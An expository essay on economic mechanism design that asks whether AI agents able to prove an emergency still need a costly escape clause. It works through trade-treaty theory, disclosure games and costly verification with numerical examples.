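# Whether AI agents that can prove an emergency still need a price on escape clauses

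## What an escape clause is and why it carries a price

An escape clause is a provision that lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking the agreement. The obligation can be any promise the party has made, such as keeping a tariff below a ceiling, holding an exchange rate, or delivering a set amount of computing power each day. The rest of the agreement stays in force during the suspension, and the party goes back to keeping its promise afterwards.

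The best-known escape clauses come from trade. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) worked out the standard theory for tariff treaties. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1940s treaty from which the World Trade Organization (WTO) grew, lets a member raise its barriers again when imports do "serious injury" to one of its industries. The Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates allowed a country to devalue in a "fundamental disequilibrium", though economists could not agree on what that was. Most arms control treaties lack such clauses. Some let a state withdraw after giving notice, but withdrawal ends the obligation instead of pausing it.

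Using an escape clause normally carries a price. A country that invoked Article XIX under the original GATT rules had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner argue that without such a price, countries would invoke the clause all the time and the agreement would lose its force. This assumes that the other parties cannot tell a real emergency from an excuse. AI agents, programs that act and strike agreements on someone's behalf, might be able to show the other side their code, reasoning or sensor data, which puts the assumption in doubt. Whether the price could then be dropped depends on its purpose.

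### False claims

A party is in hardship when complying hurts it more than its suspension would hurt the others. Suspension then leaves the parties better off overall, and if they could all see each other's situations, they would write "suspend in hardship" into the agreement. Usually they cannot, because each party has private information, meaning knowledge of its own situation that the others lack. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), a lay guide to the theory of rules for people who know different things, gives the example of a well-insured worker who claims to be sick in order to work less. A party makes the same kind of false claim when it invokes an escape clause without being in hardship. The problem can arise even when the information is only partly private. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, the economists Bagwell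 and Staiger (2005) grant that trading partners can often see that a government is under pressure, but the problem remains if they cannot verify how much.

An example with two agents shows how much damage this does. Agent A has promised agent B a service in every period. In one period in ten, agent A is in hardship and gains 10 by suspending the service. In the other nine, it gains only 3 by suspending, because the service is a nuisance to provide. Agent B loses 5 whenever agent A suspends. The total is the sum of both agents' gains and losses, measured relative to agent A always complying.

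Ideally, agent A suspends only in hardship. This happens in one period in ten and yields a joint gain of 10 − 5 = 5, so the clause is worth 0.5 a period. If the clause is free and nobody checks for hardship, agent A suspends in every period because it always gains by doing so. Each of the nine ordinary periods then produces a joint loss of 2, and the clause is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3 a period. Agent B loses 5 every period and would have done better to refuse the clause, or the whole agreement.

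Bagwell and Staiger found an equivalent result for tariffs. Suppose a treaty sets a low ceiling for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times, and only each government knows whether its own times are exceptional. Any government that wants a tariff above the low ceiling will claim the exception. Only the higher ceiling then limits tariffs, so the escape clause adds nothing.

Next, suppose agent A must pay 3 whenever it suspends, and the payment is destroyed. In an ordinary period the price cancels the gain of 3, so agent A has no reason to suspend (a price slightly above 3 breaks the tie). In hardship it still gains 7 after paying. Agent A's choice therefore reveals its situation without anyone having to ask about it or check the answer. Economists call this screening, which means setting terms so that parties reveal their private situations by what they choose. The terms work because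 they satisfy incentive compatibility, meaning that no party gains by acting as if its private situation were different. With an exit price of *k*, agent A must want to suspend in hardship, so 10 − *k* ≥ 0, and must not want to in ordinary times, so 3 − *k* ≤ 0. Any price from 3 to 10 satisfies both conditions.

Higher prices in that range waste more, though. At a price of 3, the clause is worth 0.1 × (10 − 5 − 3) = 0.2 a period more than constant compliance. At 5 it adds nothing, and at 7 it loses 0.2 a period, although it separates real emergencies from false ones perfectly. The best burnt price is therefore the lowest one that deters false claims, and that minimum depends on the temptation in ordinary periods. If agent A gained 4.5 in ordinary periods instead of 3, the price would have to rise to 4.5 and the clause would be worth only 0.05.

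### Rosendorff and Milner's trade game

In practice, pressure has more than two levels, and a party can leave the agreement if the price of using the escape clause is too high. The example leaves out both, but Rosendorff and Milner include them in their model.

Two countries sell the same good to each other. Each government sets its own import barriers and cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and the profits of its domestic firm. The weight each government puts on those profits, γ, is drawn at random each period. It is high when the firm's lobbying is effective and low when it is not. A government knows its own current γ, but not the other government's, and it does not know either government's future values.

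Within a period a country can end up with one of four payoffs. If both keep their barriers low, each gets P. If both raise them, each gets N, which is less. A country that raises its barriers alone gets D, the best payoff of all, and leaves its partner with S, the worst. The order D > P > N > S makes this a Prisoners' Dilemma: whatever the other side does, cheating pays, and when both cheat both are worse off than if neither had. The gain from cheating on a partner that complies is D − P. Rosendorff and Milner write it *B*(γ), because it grows with the political pressure. (The γ in brackets keeps the symbol apart from agent B.)

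No court enforces the treaty, so the two countries comply only to avoid losing future cooperation. In the version without an escape clause, each country cooperates until the other cheats, then stops for good. This threat works only if a country still prefers to comply when its temptation to cheat is greatest. The largest possible *B*(γ) must therefore be smaller than δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N), where P and N are now averages over future shocks and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a country gives to the next period relative to this one. Suppose the largest temptation is 10 and cooperation is worth 2 more per period than its collapse. Then δ has to exceed 10/12, or about 0.83. If governments are less patient than that, a single bad enough shock ends the treaty permanently.

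The escape clause gives a country a third option besides complying and cheating, which is to raise its barriers and pay a price *k*. Against a partner that complies, the country gets D − *k* and the partner gets S, just as it would if the country had cheated. No one receives *k* in the payoff table, so it is a deadweight cost. It is easy to mistake *k* for compensation, because GATT members who used Article XIX did owe compensation, and Bagwell and Staiger describe the earlier model as one with a fixed compensation payment.

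A country's behavior now depends on *B*(γ), *k* and a limit *K*. *K* is the price at which paying for a suspension and then returning to the treaty is worth as much to a country as defecting and leaving the treaty forever.

- When *B*(γ) is below *k*, the country complies. The pressure is not worth the price.
- When *B*(γ) lies between *k* and *K*, the country suspends and pays.
- When *B*(γ) and *k* are both above *K*, the country abandons the agreement.

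That leaves the case of a shock above *K* with a price below it. Rosendorff and Milner cover it with a shorter rule, that a country stays in whenever the smaller of *B*(γ) and *k* is at most *K*. However hard the pressure, paying *k* costs less than losing the future. A treaty with a price under the limit therefore survives shocks of any size, which the treaty without a clause cannot do. (The comparison of *B*(γ) with *k* is itself a simplification, because the partner may be suspending in the same period. In the appendix the country weighs *k* against an average of *B*(γ) and N − S, the gain from suspending against a partner who is suspending too.)

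Rosendorff and Milner also conclude that, for any δ, some price sustains cooperation. This result is weaker than it seems, because their definition counts a paid suspension as cooperation. Impatient governments have a low *K*, so the price must also be low. Governments invoke a nearly free clause nearly all the time, so the treaty formally remains in force while its members mostly ignore it.

In the model, the countries therefore bargain over the price before trade begins. Two identical countries agree on the *k* that makes the whole game worth most to each, or on the limit *K* if the best price would exceed it. If the price is too low, suspensions are frequent and there is little real liberalization. If it is above *K*, nobody uses the clause, and a severe shock eventually ends the regime. Rosendorff and Milner see something similar in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which became steadily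 less tolerant of realignments until Britain and Italy left in 1992. Countries that differ would disagree about *k*, with the one better able to absorb shocks wanting it higher, but the model does not solve that bargain.

The historical record fits the prediction that governments use an escape clause less when it costs more. GATT members invoked Article XIX 150 times from 1950 to 1994, but they invoked the antidumping clause, which allows duties on goods sold below fair value and requires no compensation, more than two thousand times after 1970. However, Article XIX also had the highest standard of proof of all the GATT safeguards, so governments may have avoided it as much for the burden of proof as for the compensation. Rosendorff and Milner discuss a similar explanation for American firms, that they file antidumping complaints because escape clause petitions seldom succeed. They answer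 that the petitions fail because relief would cost the government so much. That may be right, but the figures they report don't show which explanation is correct.

### The two jobs of the price

The price keeps out false claims, as the example with agents A and B shows. In the trade game, it also marks a suspension as different from a defection, so that no retaliation follows.

Suppose agent A stops the service one morning. Agent B can't tell from the missing delivery whether agent A is in trouble for a day or has quit for good. Without a court to enforce it, the agreement depends on the threat that a breach will end it, so agent B has to decide at once whether this was a breach. If it retaliates against every interruption, the escape clause is useless, but if it lets every interruption pass, the threat no longer deters breaches.

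A party that means to quit has no reason to pay the price *k*, since plain defection brings D and the clause brings only D − *k*. If agent A visibly pays, the others can therefore infer that it gains at least *k* from suspending today and that the future of the agreement is worth at least *k* to it. Rosendorff and Milner describe the payment as a signal that a country intends to comply later. Nobody has to force the payment, because a country pays to keep its standing. The institution only has to check that the payment took place and inform the others, who punish only suspensions without payment. In Rosendorff and Milner's account, the partner accepts the loss because it may want to use the clause itself another year.

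Economists call these two jobs screening and signalling. In screening, the less informed side offers a menu and learns from the choice, while in signalling, the informed side takes an observable and costly action to make its private information believable (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001). Insurers screen when they offer a lower premium for a higher deductible, an example from the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on the award to George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz. An escape clause with a price is also a menu, since a party can either comply and pay nothing or suspend and pay *k*. If the payment is public, it is also a signal.

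The jobs put different bounds on the price. Keeping out false claims requires a *k* above the ordinary temptation, which is 3 in the example. Marking the suspension requires a *k* no higher than *K*, because above that limit a party under pressure leaves without paying, and there is no payment to see. The mark must be visible, and it must also be something that a defector would not or could not produce. If agent A could distinguish a suspension from a defection by filing a free notice, a defector would file one too and gain a few more periods of patience. A payment meets that test, and a proof of the emergency might as well, though a proof that agent A is in trouble today is weak evidence of whether it will be back tomorrow.

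### Burnt price against compensation

The screening argument doesn't require the price to be wasted, because agent A's choice depends on how much it gives up, regardless of who receives it. Suppose agent A pays agent B 5 for each suspension. Agent A complies in ordinary periods, when suspending would gain it 3, and suspends in hardship, when suspending gains it 10. Agent B loses 5 from the suspension and receives 5, so it is no worse off. The clause is worth 0.5 a period, the full ideal, without any check on whether the hardship was real.

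| Arrangement | Agent A, per period | Agent B, per period | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A always complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free exit, unchecked | 3.7 | −5 | −1.3 |
| Exit in hardship only, at no price | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Burnt price of 3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Compensation of 5 paid to agent B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Bagwell and Staiger prove the general version for tariffs. When a government that raises its tariff pays the government it harms, the payment shifts surplus between them without destroying any. If the payment rises with the pressure a government claims to face, sufficiently patient governments can reach the fully efficient tariff in every period. They must be patient because a government could raise its tariff and then not pay, and again only concern for the future deters it.

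If the parties can pay each other, an escape clause can carry a price without waste, so proof of the emergency would save little. If they cannot, the price becomes wasteful and worth removing. One obstacle is the lack of a means of payment. Governments almost never pay each other cash over trade. Maggi and Staiger (2011), in *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation*, know of no cash compensation under Article XIX and of only two cases in the settlement of GATT and WTO disputes. The injured country usually raises its own tariffs instead, which hurts its own consumers as well as the other side's exporters. Part of what one country gives up therefore never reaches the other. Maggi and Staiger find that when transfers lose value in this way, the best damages are less than the full harm, because a larger payment also wastes more. Two software agents whose owners have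 given them no account, common currency or authority to spend would be even worse placed.

The other obstacle is measuring the harm. Maggi and Staiger point out that a damages rule needs a verifiable loss, and that verification is likely to be very imperfect in practice. In the two-state example, a wrong figure would not reduce the total, since any payment between 3 and 10 leads agent A to suspend only in the right periods and merely changes how the 0.5 is divided. With many possible levels of pressure, a wrong figure would reduce the total. If agent A sometimes gained 4 from suspending and the payment were 3.5, it would suspend in those periods too, at a joint loss of 1 each time. Agent B also has private information about its own losses and a strong incentive to overstate them.

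Parties who can neither pay nor measure can still burn something or make agent A wait before it uses the clause again. Since 1995 the WTO's rules have barred a country from reimposing safeguard protection in an industry for as long as the last protection lasted. Bagwell and Staiger show that a rule of this type can work as a price, because a government that uses the clause on a weak pretext can't use it if a real need arises during the wait. Their proof that it beats a plain tariff ceiling assumes patient governments and shocks spread evenly over their range. In the example, a patient agent A would need a wait of at least five periods after each use before it stopped making false claims. The clause would then be worth about 0.33 a period, which is better than burning 3 but still short of 0.5, because some real emergencies fall within the wait and agent A must then take the loss of 10 or break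 the agreement.

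## The argument that a provable emergency needs no price

The burnt price in the example makes up for something agent B lacks, a way to tell a real emergency from an excuse. If agent A can prove that it is in hardship, agent B no longer has to infer this from how much agent A is willing to lose. The argument for dropping the price has four premises:

1. The price is there to keep out false claims.
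2. A party in an emergency can prove it to the other party.
3. A party that can prove its emergency will do so.
4. The parties can make the agreement depend on the proof, and all of them keep to it.

Therefore the price only destroys value.

An agreement that fits these premises contains a proof-triggered clause, an escape clause that a party can use without paying a price, but only if it proves its emergency. A party that suspends its obligations without proof has broken the agreement, and the others respond as they would to any other breach.

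The reasoning is familiar in economics. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a company whose headquarters sets spending limits for a manager who has private information and always wants to spend too much. If the manager had no private information, headquarters could fix the right level of spending for every situation in advance, and nobody would need to pay for an exception.

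Some real escape clauses can already be invoked with proof. Pension plans often put a price on exit by penalizing early withdrawals, but Halac and Yared note that savers who can document one of the circumstances listed in the plan avoid the penalty. Germany's fiscal rule limits government borrowing but has an escape clause for natural disasters and other unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Until 2010 the clause covered any "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which is much harder to prove or refute than a flood.

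### What proof is worth in the example

Suppose agent A gains 10 by suspending in hardship and 3 by suspending in ordinary periods. It has a log that records hardship when it occurs, and agent B can check the log for free.

When the clause requires proof, agent A suspends only in the one period in ten when it has a hardship to show. The clause then reaches the ideal of 0.5 a period, compared with 0.2 when agent A must burn 3 to suspend. Proof therefore adds 0.3 a period, which is the 3 that agent A no longer burns multiplied by the one-in-ten frequency of real emergencies.

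That figure depends on what the parties would do without proof. If agent A gained 4.5 in ordinary periods, the burnt price would have to be 4.5 and proof would be worth 0.45. Compared with a waiting period between uses, which yields about 0.33, proof adds 0.17. Compared with compensation of 5 paid to agent B, proof adds nothing to the total and leaves agent B worse off. Agent B loses 0.5 a period under the proof-triggered clause and nothing when compensated, so it would need another reason to sign, such as having the same clause for its own emergencies.

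Proof can replace the price because only an agent with a real emergency can produce it. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), defines a piece of evidence by the set of people who could have presented it. Someone who can play the piano can perform a sonata or bang on the keys, while someone who can't play can only bang. Performing the sonata therefore proves the skill, but banging on the keys doesn't prove its absence. Similarly, agent A may be able to prove a hardship when there is one but have no way to prove that there is none. A proof-triggered clause needs only the proof of hardship.

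Without evidence, the price has to lie between 3 and 10 to separate real emergencies from false ones. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that evidence removes some of the conditions behind such limits. If parties can present all their evidence, the agreement has to stop a party from posing as another type only when that party could produce the other type's evidence. Agent A has no hardship log in an ordinary period, so the lower limit of 3 no longer applies. Any price up to 10 now works, and the best one is zero.

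The survey's second condition is that some response must be bad enough to deter a party from presenting the wrong evidence or none. In the example, suspending without a log must lower agent A's payoff by at least 3. The clause needs a penalty of this size, but the penalty is never imposed as long as the threat of it works.

### Known, observed and provable

The argument requires that an agent can prove its emergency, which is easy to confuse with the agent knowing about it privately or both sides observing it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates private information with a doctor who knows that he is the best in existence but cannot show this to a patient at any reasonable cost.

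Both sides can also know a fact that neither can prove to anyone else. Economists call such a fact observable but not verifiable. Suppose agents A and B share a server and both notice one morning that it is too slow to run the service, but neither keeps a record. If A suspends and B complains, B has a reason to deny what it saw, because it loses 5 whenever an excuse succeeds. An arbitrator would then have only A's claim and B's denial.

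A fact is verifiable if a party can prove it to whoever decides whether the clause applies. Grossman's example is the weight of a diamond, which any objective third party can check on a scale. If agent B decides, proof to agent B is enough, though agent B has an interest in finding fault with it. If a court or a program decides, the evidence must meet the standard of that court or program, and agent B's own observations don't count. The same distinction matters in disputes over product warranties. *Warranties, Performance, and the Resolution of Buyer-Seller Disputes* (Palfrey and Romer, 1983) includes in its framework both what buyer and seller can each observe and how costly and accurate the dispute procedure is.

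When parties can't prove a fact, they sometimes agree to rely on a provable one that tends to accompany it. A car buyer can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built the car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so in Grossman's example the manufacturer gives a warranty against breakdown. Agents A and B could likewise open the clause whenever the server is down for an hour. This test will sometimes be wrong, because in some outages agent A would gain only 3 from suspending, and some real hardships happen while the server is running.

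### Why a party with proof shows it

In the two-state example, agent A has a clear reason to show its log, since in hardship it gains 10 by doing so and nothing by keeping quiet. The incentive is less clear if emergencies come in degrees, or if the agreement does not specify what happens when a party offers no proof. Agent B then has to decide what to infer when A shows no log.

Grossman answers this with the example of a seller of boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, the buyer knows that the seller has counted them, and the seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If the label is blank, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the seller writes "at least six", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller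 foresees this, so he gains nothing by being vague and discloses the full number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may hide but not falsify them. The buyer decides how much to buy. This game has some odd equilibria, such as one in which the buyer resolves to ignore every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom ruled these out by requiring the buyer to act in its own interest on any report it receives. Every remaining equilibrium has full disclosure, which economists call unravelling.

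Unlike a seller, who wants to look good, agent A wants to look badly off, so the most severe cases are disclosed first. Suppose emergencies range in severity from 0 to 9, with every level equally likely, and agent B tolerates a cut in service that matches the severity it infers. If all agents stayed silent, agent B would assume the average, 4.5, so an agent at 9 would do better by showing its log. Once it does, the average among the silent agents falls, so an agent at 8 shows its log too, and the process continues down the scale. In the end, agent B takes silence to mean a severity of 0, or nothing to show.

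This result supports the premise that parties with proof will use it, but under narrow conditions. Grossman assumes that disclosing a fact and checking it cost next to nothing, and that buyers know the seller is informed. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify even the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. When later work relaxed these conditions one at a time, unravelling often stopped.

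### When silence hides something

Sometimes the other side cannot be sure that any evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's earnings. In the Dye model, as Ben-Porath and colleagues describe it, each informed party either can prove its situation exactly or has no evidence, and nobody else knows which. Silence may then mean only that a party has no evidence, so a party whose evidence would show a weak case can stay silent without giving that away.

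Suppose severity runs from 0 to 9 and agent A's log survives an emergency three times in four. Agent B's estimate of a silent agent's severity then settles at 3. An agent that still has its log shows it if its severity is above 3 and hides it if its severity is below 3, since B will then treat it as a 3. The estimate is consistent because half of the silent agents have lost their logs and average 4.5, while the other half are hiding their logs and average 1.5, so silent agents average 3 overall. Agents with minor problems therefore get more tolerance than they deserve, and an agent at 9 that has lost its log gets far less than it deserves.

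A written rule can stop the hiding, but it can't restore the lost logs. In the two-state example, a clause that opens only on proof would protect three in four real emergencies and be worth 0.375 a period. This beats the burnt price, and would as long as logs survived more than 40% of the time. Excusing unproved suspensions as well would be much worse, because Agent A would then suspend in every ordinary period. That would lose 1.8 a period in total to gain 0.125 from protecting the remaining emergencies. A price might still be useful for the one real emergency in four that the strict rule leaves unprotected.

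Unravelling also stops when agents must give something up to present evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues credit the standard model to Verrecchia (1983), where agents disclose only if they gain enough by it. On the scale from 0 to 9, suppose every log survives but showing it takes 2 off an agent's payoff. Agents at 4 or below then stay silent, and agent B treats them all as 2, their average. An agent at 4 is indifferent, because it gets 2 whether or not it shows its log.

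In the two-state example, the cost of proof can instead leave the agents worse off than they would be without the clause, even though every party with proof shows it. Agent A gains 10 from a suspension in hardship and would pay almost that much to prove the hardship, but the suspension is worth only 5 to the two agents together. If proof costs 7, agent A still provides it, and each use of the clause produces a joint loss of 2. The cost of proof is then a price that only honest claimants pay and nobody receives.

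Even if an agent can supply evidence without effort, the reviewer may not have time to check all of it. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favorable pieces. Similarly, an agent with a thousand sensor readings, facing a reviewer with time for ten, would show the ten most severe. The reviewer can infer that the other readings are no more severe than the mildest one shown, but it learns less than it would from the full record.

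Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a remedy, which they trace to Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in which the reviewer chooses at random what to see. In their example, a claimant is entitled to 1 if it holds two documents, but it has time to show only one. The reviewer asks for one of the two at random and fines the claimant 10 if it can't produce it. The fine is necessary, although no honest claimant ever pays it, because it means a claimant with only one document expects to lose 4.5.

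Senders can also do better by withholding evidence when the other side has only a few possible responses. Grossman's and Milgrom's buyers can gradually adjust what they pay or how much they buy, so slightly better evidence always brings a slightly better response. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, show that if the buyer can only say yes or no, a seller with a very good product may not mind sending the same vague message as sellers with worse products, as long as the buyer still says yes.

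*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the gain with an example. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a buyer takes the expensive bundle only if it expects quality of at least 0.75, and the seller profits only from the bundle. If he reveals the exact quality, he sells the bundle a quarter of the time. If he proves only that quality is above 0.5, the buyer expects 0.75 and buys, so he sells it half of the time. No seller gains by revealing more, because those above 0.5 already make the sale and those below 0.5 couldn't make it anyway.

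Agent B's response to a suspension is similarly coarse, since it either excuses the suspension or retaliates. Suppose an arbitrator who weighs both agents' interests makes this choice for agent B, and hardship strikes in four periods in ten instead of one. If agent A suspends every time without explanation, the joint result is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8 a period. This is better than refusing every suspension, so the arbitrator excuses them all and agent A has no reason to show its log, even though proof would raise the result to 2.0. This can happen whenever hardship occurs in more than two periods in seven. In the original example it occurs in only one in ten, so the arbitrator would insist on proof.

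A clause that refuses every unproved suspension solves this problem if the arbitrator always enforces it. The premise that parties will prove their emergencies therefore depends partly on whether they have agreed on what happens without proof.

### Objections to the premises

Depending on the design, a price may do more than keep out false claims. In Rosendorff and Milner's trade game, it also signals that the party will return to compliance, and proof of a current emergency is only weak evidence of that. Germany's fiscal rule handles the return separately by requiring Parliament to approve both the use of the clause and a plan for paying off the extra deficit. A price may also discourage a party from causing its own emergency, a deterrent that is lost in a clause without a price.

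Whether a party can prove its emergency depends mostly on circumstances, although builders can equip agents to keep better records. Hardship is measured by comparing what agent A would lose by complying with what agent B would lose from suspension, but a log records only events. A log can show that the server failed without showing that agent A stood to lose 10, and it may be forged. Ben-Porath and colleagues say that a house deed proves only that its holder has owned the house or has acquired a forged document.

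The premise that parties will show their proof also depends mainly on their circumstances, though a rule that gives no benefit to a party that stays silent helps. A party in a real emergency may not have the evidence when it needs it. In *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026), a party has to search for evidence to show. A party that has proof may still withhold it if revealing details of its business would hurt more than the suspension would help.

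This premise is about design, since the parties choose whether the agreement depends on proof, but holding everyone to that choice is harder. Ben-Porath and colleagues report that a neutral judge deciding whether to accept or reject a claim often does as well in some equilibrium without binding itself in advance as it could by doing so. Agent B is not neutral, because it loses 5 every time it accepts a claim, even when the emergency is genuine. It will honor a valid proof only if it values the future of the agreement or its own later use of the clause at more than 5, or if something else makes the decision, such as a program it cannot change after signing.

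## Verification that costs something, in theory and in trade agreements

So far, we have assumed that agent B can check agent A's log for free. Usually someone has to collect the records, pay an auditor or wait for a ruling, and the parties have to weigh that expense or delay against the burnt price that checking would replace.

Suppose an audit costs *c* and always finds the truth, and agent B orders one whenever agent A claims hardship. The audit would expose a false claim, so agent A claims hardship only in a real emergency, which happens in one period in ten. The clause is then worth 0.1 × (5 − *c*) a period. Burning 3 yields 0.2, so auditing is better whenever *c* is below 3. Only *c* and 3 need comparing because the parties incur either cost in the same periods. An audit must cost less than about 1.7 to beat a waiting period between uses, and it never beats compensation that agent A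 can pay.

The burnt price has to match the temptation to make a false claim in ordinary periods, while the cost of an audit depends on how hard the facts are to establish. If agent A gained 4.5 from a false claim, audits costing up to 4.5 would be worth buying. Audits are therefore most useful where the temptation is strong and the facts are easy to establish.

If agent A pays for the audit and *c* is 3 or more, the fee alone deters false claims. The audit then works only as a burnt price, and the parties could burn 3 instead. The auditor's findings matter only when *c* is low enough that agent A would pay it to get away with a false claim.

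### Checking only the bad outcomes

The theory of such audits starts with Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). Two people share a risk, and one has a varying income that only he can see. He can call for verification, which reveals his income to the other person without error but uses up some of it. Before either knows the income, they agree on when he will call for verification and how much he will pay the other in each case.

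The debtor will report honestly under two conditions. Without verification, his payment has to be a fixed sum, because it can't depend on something only he knows. With verification, the payment plus the cost of verifying must be less than the fixed sum, or he would keep quiet and pay the fixed sum. If he normally owes 10 and verification costs 2, he will reveal a bad year only if that brings his payment below 8.

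Townsend proved, under some assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, that in the best contract of this kind the insured person calls for verification only when his income falls below a cutoff. This resembles ordinary debt, where a firm pays its lenders a fixed amount unless it does badly enough to declare bankruptcy, and outsiders go through its books only then. It also resembles insurance with a deductible, where the policyholder files a claim only if the loss is large enough. In one of Townsend's examples, verification uses up a fraction of each insurance payment. As that fraction rises from zero towards one, the contract goes from covering every loss to covering none.

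An escape clause also needs something like a deductible, because a small emergency can be real and still not be worth proving. Agent B loses 5 when agent A suspends, so agent A is in hardship whenever it gains more than 5 by suspending. If an audit costs 1, a suspension that gains agent A 5.5 leaves the two agents together 0.5 better off before the audit but 0.5 worse off after it. The clause should therefore apply only when agent A gains more than 6. The agreement has to exclude smaller hardships in advance, because agent A doesn't bear agent B's loss and so won't hold back on its own.

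### How often to audit

Agent B doesn't have to audit every claim. Townsend showed that a contract with random verification can beat the best contract in which verification is either certain or absent. The threat of an audit is enough to keep people honest, and the parties save the cost of verification whenever a claim isn't picked. He mentions bank examinations and tax audits, where authorities already choose partly at random whom to check.

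In the example, suppose agent B audits each claim with probability *q*. If the audit exposes a false claim, agent B refuses the suspension and agent A also loses *f*. By making a false claim in an ordinary period, agent A then gains 3 with probability 1 − *q* and loses *f* with probability *q*, so the claim is not worth making once *q* reaches 3/(3 + *f*). If *f* is zero, agent B has to audit every claim, because a refused false claim leaves agent A no worse off than complying would. If *f* is 3, auditing half of the claims is enough, and if *f* is 12, auditing one in five is enough.

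This makes costly audits worthwhile. When an audit costs 4, the clause is worth only 0.1 a period if every claim is audited, less than with a burnt price of 3. With a penalty of 12 and one claim in five audited, the average audit cost per claim falls to 0.8 and the clause is worth 0.42 a period. In general, random audits beat the burnt price as long as the audit cost *c* is below 3 + *f*, where *f* is the penalty.

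By this calculation, an enormous penalty with almost no audits seems best. Townsend noticed that if a person can be made badly enough off, the parties can come as close as they like to the result with free verification. Halac and Yared point out that in this case there is no best rule, since a rarer audit with a harsher penalty is always better. A workable rule for random audits therefore needs a limit on the penalty. Agent A can always leave the agreement instead of paying, so its limit is what it would lose by leaving. If the future of the agreement is worth 12 to agent A, the penalty *f* can't be more than 12.

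The limit can also change over time. *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality* (Li and Libgober, 2026) studies a company's board that wants to make one good acquisition and a chief executive who wants any acquisition to go through. A new candidate appears in each period. The chief executive knows whether it is good, and the board can pay to find out. When audits are cheap and there is plenty of time, the board does best to accept any candidate the executive reports as good, unless an audit shows otherwise, and to set a deadline at which it will accept whatever candidate is available. It audits reports at random, less often as the deadline approaches, and ends the search if it catches a lie. Close to the deadline, the executive is nearly sure of getting a deal by waiting, so he has more to lose from being caught and the board needs fewer audits to keep him honest.

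The pattern can reverse when time is short. If the board would rather buy nothing than a bad company, it rejects bad candidates even in the last period, so an executive near the end has little to lose by lying. The board then has to audit more often as the end approaches. An escape clause in an agreement about to expire is similar. Agent A loses less from being caught as the remaining periods run out, so agent B has to audit a larger share of A's claims.

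Agent B also needs a reason to audit. If audits deter every false claim, every claim is genuine, and an audit costs agent B *c* without telling it anything new. If agent B decided case by case, it would stop auditing, and agent A would then start making false claims. Agent B saves 5 by exposing a false claim, so an audit is worthwhile only if at least *c*/5 of the claims are false. At a cost of 1, this is one claim in five, so agent A would make a false claim in roughly one ordinary period in 36.

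The parties can avoid this by fixing the audit policy in advance. Halac and Yared think this is realistic when every claim is audited, since institutions often make sure that nobody can refuse an audit and that outsiders can see whether it took place. They are more doubtful about random audits. To check that agent B audits one claim in five, an outsider would have to monitor the draw, because a single missing audit doesn't show that B broke the policy.

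### A cap with an audited escape

Agent A can only comply or suspend. Many agreements give a party more choice, such as how much to spend or how high to set a tariff. In Halac and Yared's example, a company's division manager chooses how much to spend and wants to overspend. Headquarters can't use payments to influence the manager, but it can pay for an audit that reveals how much the division needs.

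Halac and Yared find that if audits are cheap enough, but still worth doing at all, headquarters does best with a cap and an audited escape. The manager may spend any amount up to the cap without explanation. Above a second, higher cutoff, the manager can ask for an audit and then gets exactly what the division needs. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared 2020), the published version of the paper, keeps this result. Such rules are common. The paper's examples include division budgets that managers can exceed by documenting a project, and sales staff who may offer small discounts freely but need a supervisor's approval for large ones.

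Suppose, for example, that the need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the manager always wants to spend 0.2 more than that. Headquarters' loss is half the square of the gap between spending and need, so a manager who spends freely causes a loss of ½ × 0.2² = 0.02.

Without audits, headquarters can only set a cap. The best cap is 0.8, which constrains managers with a need above 0.6 and equals their average need. Managers below 0.6 overspend by 0.2, which adds 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 to the expected loss. Those above 0.6 all spend 0.8, too much for some and too little for others, which adds about 0.0027. The total is about 0.0147.

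When each audit costs 0.005, the best cap falls to 0.1, and headquarters audits every need above 0.2. Managers with a need below 0.2 all spend 0.1, because each wants to spend at least 0.2. They add only about 0.0003 to the loss. The other 80% spend the right amount, but auditing them at 0.005 each adds 0.004. The total loss is about 0.0043, less than a third of the loss without audits.

The cutoff is 0.2 because a manager at that point would be 0.1 short under the cap. The loss from that shortfall is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, exactly the cost of an audit. Below the cutoff, an audit costs more than the error it corrects. For the same reason, headquarters should never audit everyone, however cheap audits are. Auditing everyone in the example costs 0.005, and headquarters saves money by letting managers with the smallest needs spend a small fixed amount unchecked.

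The cap falls a long way because audits both give managers with large needs the right amount and stop other managers from claiming large needs. Without audits, headquarters has to set the cap high enough for the largest needs, and managers with middling needs take advantage of it. Once large needs go through the audited escape, headquarters can set the cap for small needs alone.

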